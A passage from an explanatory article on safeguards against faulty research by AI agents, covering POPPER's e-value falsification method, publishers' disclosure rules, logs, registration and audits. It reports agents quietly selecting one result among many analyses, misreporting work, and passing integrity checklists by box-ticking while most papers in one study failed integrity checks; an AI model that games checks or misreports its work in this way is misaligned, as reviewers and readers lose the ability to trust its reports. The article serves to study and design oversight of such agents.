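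Holding back data also makes studies less precise. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect using all its data would have only about a 51% chance using half. And a bias that affects the whole dataset will affect the holdout too. If depressed people have less vitamin D because they go outside less, the correlation will appear in both halves of NHANES.

### Tests designed to refute a claim

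Fa and Culjak want every claim from an agent's analysis of existing data to come with a serious attempt to refute it. An agent would propose other explanations and run checks that the conclusion should fail if one of those explanations is right. Gao and Xiao's agents ran such a check when they looked for a policy's supposed effect in the period before the policy began. Researchers have long known that these checks are useful but often lacked the time for them. Fa and Culjak argue that authors who can produce an analysis with almost no effort no longer have that excuse.

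They cite POPPER as evidence that agents can do such work. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe this system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Given a hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", POPPER tries to refute the corresponding null hypothesis, that the gene has no such role. One agent proposes a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and reports a p-value. POPPER then decides whether the evidence so far is strong enough or another test is needed.

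Testing until the result is significant normally produces too many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if there is no effect. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average.

Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If no bet is profitable on average, regardless of how earlier bets turned out, $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever growing to $20. Researchers can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level once the product reaches 20, without deciding in advance how many tests to run.

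POPPER's conversion formula includes a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of 0.5, it becomes

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

If there is no effect and the test is exact, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e is exactly 1. Three tests might go as follows:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
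| Third | 0.05 | 2.24 | about 28 |

The product passes 20 after the third test, so the agent can stop and reject the null hypothesis. If the third p-value had been 0.5, the product would have fallen to about 8.8 and the agent would have needed more evidence. The calculation has to include disappointing tests, because leaving them out would make the product too large.

Because testing can stop at any time, a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20 on its own, which is far stricter than the usual 0.05.

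Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER on shuffled data, in which every hypothesis was false, with a permitted error rate of 10%. It wrongly supported between 8% and 10% of the hypotheses in three collections. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, wrongly supported 17% to 31%. On the original data, POPPER supported 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that earlier research had found to be true. On one collection, it performed about as well as nine specialists in biological data and was almost ten times as fast.

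### What POPPER's error control leaves out

The limit on false positives holds only if each p-value is valid and each test is relevant to the hypothesis. When Huang, Jin and colleagues removed the relevance check, the false-positive rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78% on one collection, although the formula was the same. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents can make subtle errors even in well-defined statistical tests. For example, if an agent treats 100 measurements of one patient as 100 patients, its p-values will be too small and the product will grow too fast.

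POPPER also assumes that the language model's training was independent of the data it tests. This is hard to ensure with public databases, because the model may have read papers based on them.

The limit applies to one run on one hypothesis. A user who tests many false hypotheses could still see some pass. The limit also no longer holds if someone runs POPPER 20 times on the same hypothesis and reports only the successful run. Huang, Jin and colleagues leave for future work a way to control the share of false hypotheses among all those that pass.

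Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't establish the cause of an effect. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER has so far only analysed existing data, so it can't replace a new experiment.

### What journals, conferences and preprint servers require

Publishers' rules differ in how much authors must reveal about an agent's work. Under Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, authors must state which AI tools they used, for what tasks and where in the paper. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe an agent's role in their method only if it is important, original or non-standard. They need not mention basic help with code. An author might therefore not mention that an agent tried 100 versions of a standard analysis, even though readers would need to know this.

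NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and encourages them to submit their code, but its instructions on code and data don't mention agents' logs. The conference is stricter about position papers, which argue for a point of view. According to a NeurIPS (2026) blog post, people must write most of each position paper and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes.

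arXiv, where many researchers post papers before peer review, punishes authors who don't check what AI has written. In a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said authors are fully responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the output of a language model, they face a one-year ban. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, notes that Dietterich announced this on X and not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

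Such evidence includes citations of papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). The ban is also aimed at carelessness that leaves obvious traces, which picking one result from 100 analyses does not.

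Research funders could make registration a condition of their grants, as some already do for clinical trials. Vaccaro proposes this for experiments on AI agents and suggests that applicants explain how they will register their work. Funders would also need to pay for training, since many machine-learning researchers have little experience with registration.

### Why people remain answerable

In 2023, arXiv decided that ChatGPT could not be an author because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper (infoDOCKET, 2023). Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches the same conclusion about agents that can do research independently. Scientists who use such an agent have a duty to supervise it carefully, disclose its contribution accurately, and answer questions about the work from other scientists and the public.

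Authors can fairly be asked to answer for a choice they didn't know the agent had made, because they chose to publish the paper. If they can't explain why the agent excluded certain patients, they can find out before they submit it.

If people took this duty seriously, it would also limit the number of papers. An agent could write 75 papers in a day. At three days per paper, the time Gusev and Bernal Neira allow for a review, checking them would take up one person's whole working year of 225 days.

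### Which safeguard helps with which fault

| Safeguard | Hidden selection | Misreporting | Flawed method | Sheer volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, code and prompts | Reveal it if they cover every run | Let people or programs trace claims to the work | Help a reviewer find errors in the code | Add more material to check |
| Registered plan | Prevents it if authors follow the plan and readers can count every run | Reveals undisclosed changes to the plan | Allows criticism before the work starts | Has little effect |
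| Held-back data | Exposes results that fit only the data searched | Has little effect | Misses biases that affect all the data | Lets programs screen many results |
| Tests designed to refute | Help if authors report every test | Have little effect | Can expose other explanations | Could screen out weak claims |
| Authors' responsibility | Deters it if authors expect to be caught | Gives authors a reason to check | Gives authors a reason to seek advice | Limits output if enforced |

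The safeguards work better together. A registered plan is more useful if a log shows whether the agent followed it, and POPPER's calculation needs a record of every test.

### Cost, confidentiality and box-ticking

These checks take up some of the time that agents were supposed to save. Vaccaro accepts that registration requires more planning and sometimes makes researchers report an analysis they no longer think is best. But agents can do much of the other work cheaply. At Miao and colleagues' price per run, 20 attempts to refute a finding would cost about $34. People's time is the larger expense, so it makes sense to require the most from papers that could influence medical treatment or public policy, and less from those that only suggest ideas for further research.

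Vaccaro disputes another common view, that sharing the code is enough because anyone can cheaply rerun a computer experiment. Vaccaro argues that the final code reproduces only the path the researchers chose. The researchers already know which alternatives they tried, but outsiders would have to guess.

Logs can also expose private information. An agent may copy patients' records into the log while it works, and its notes may reveal unpublished ideas. Researchers could remove personal details or let auditors read the log on a secure computer. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later confirm that the log is the original without making its contents public.

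Confidentiality also limits how reviewers can use agents. Fa and Culjak want publishers to require a package of data and code that reviewers' agents can run and try to break. But under its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions or code with language models it has not approved, and it bans reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track from using any AI. Conferences could run approved agents on their own computers and give reviewers the results. The NeurIPS main track is already experimenting with approved AI support for reviewers.

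The rules could also become a box-ticking exercise, since an agent can fill in a checklist as easily as it writes a paper. Most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check even though the agents knew the conditions in advance. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a checklist that specifies the minimum evidence for each answer. An author who says the results are reproducible might, for instance, have to supply the random seeds and run records.

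Journals would also have to check some of that evidence. If they thoroughly audited a random 5% of papers, an author with ten papers would have about a 40% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That could deter someone who values their reputation, but less so someone who publishes under many names or doesn't expect to stay in science.
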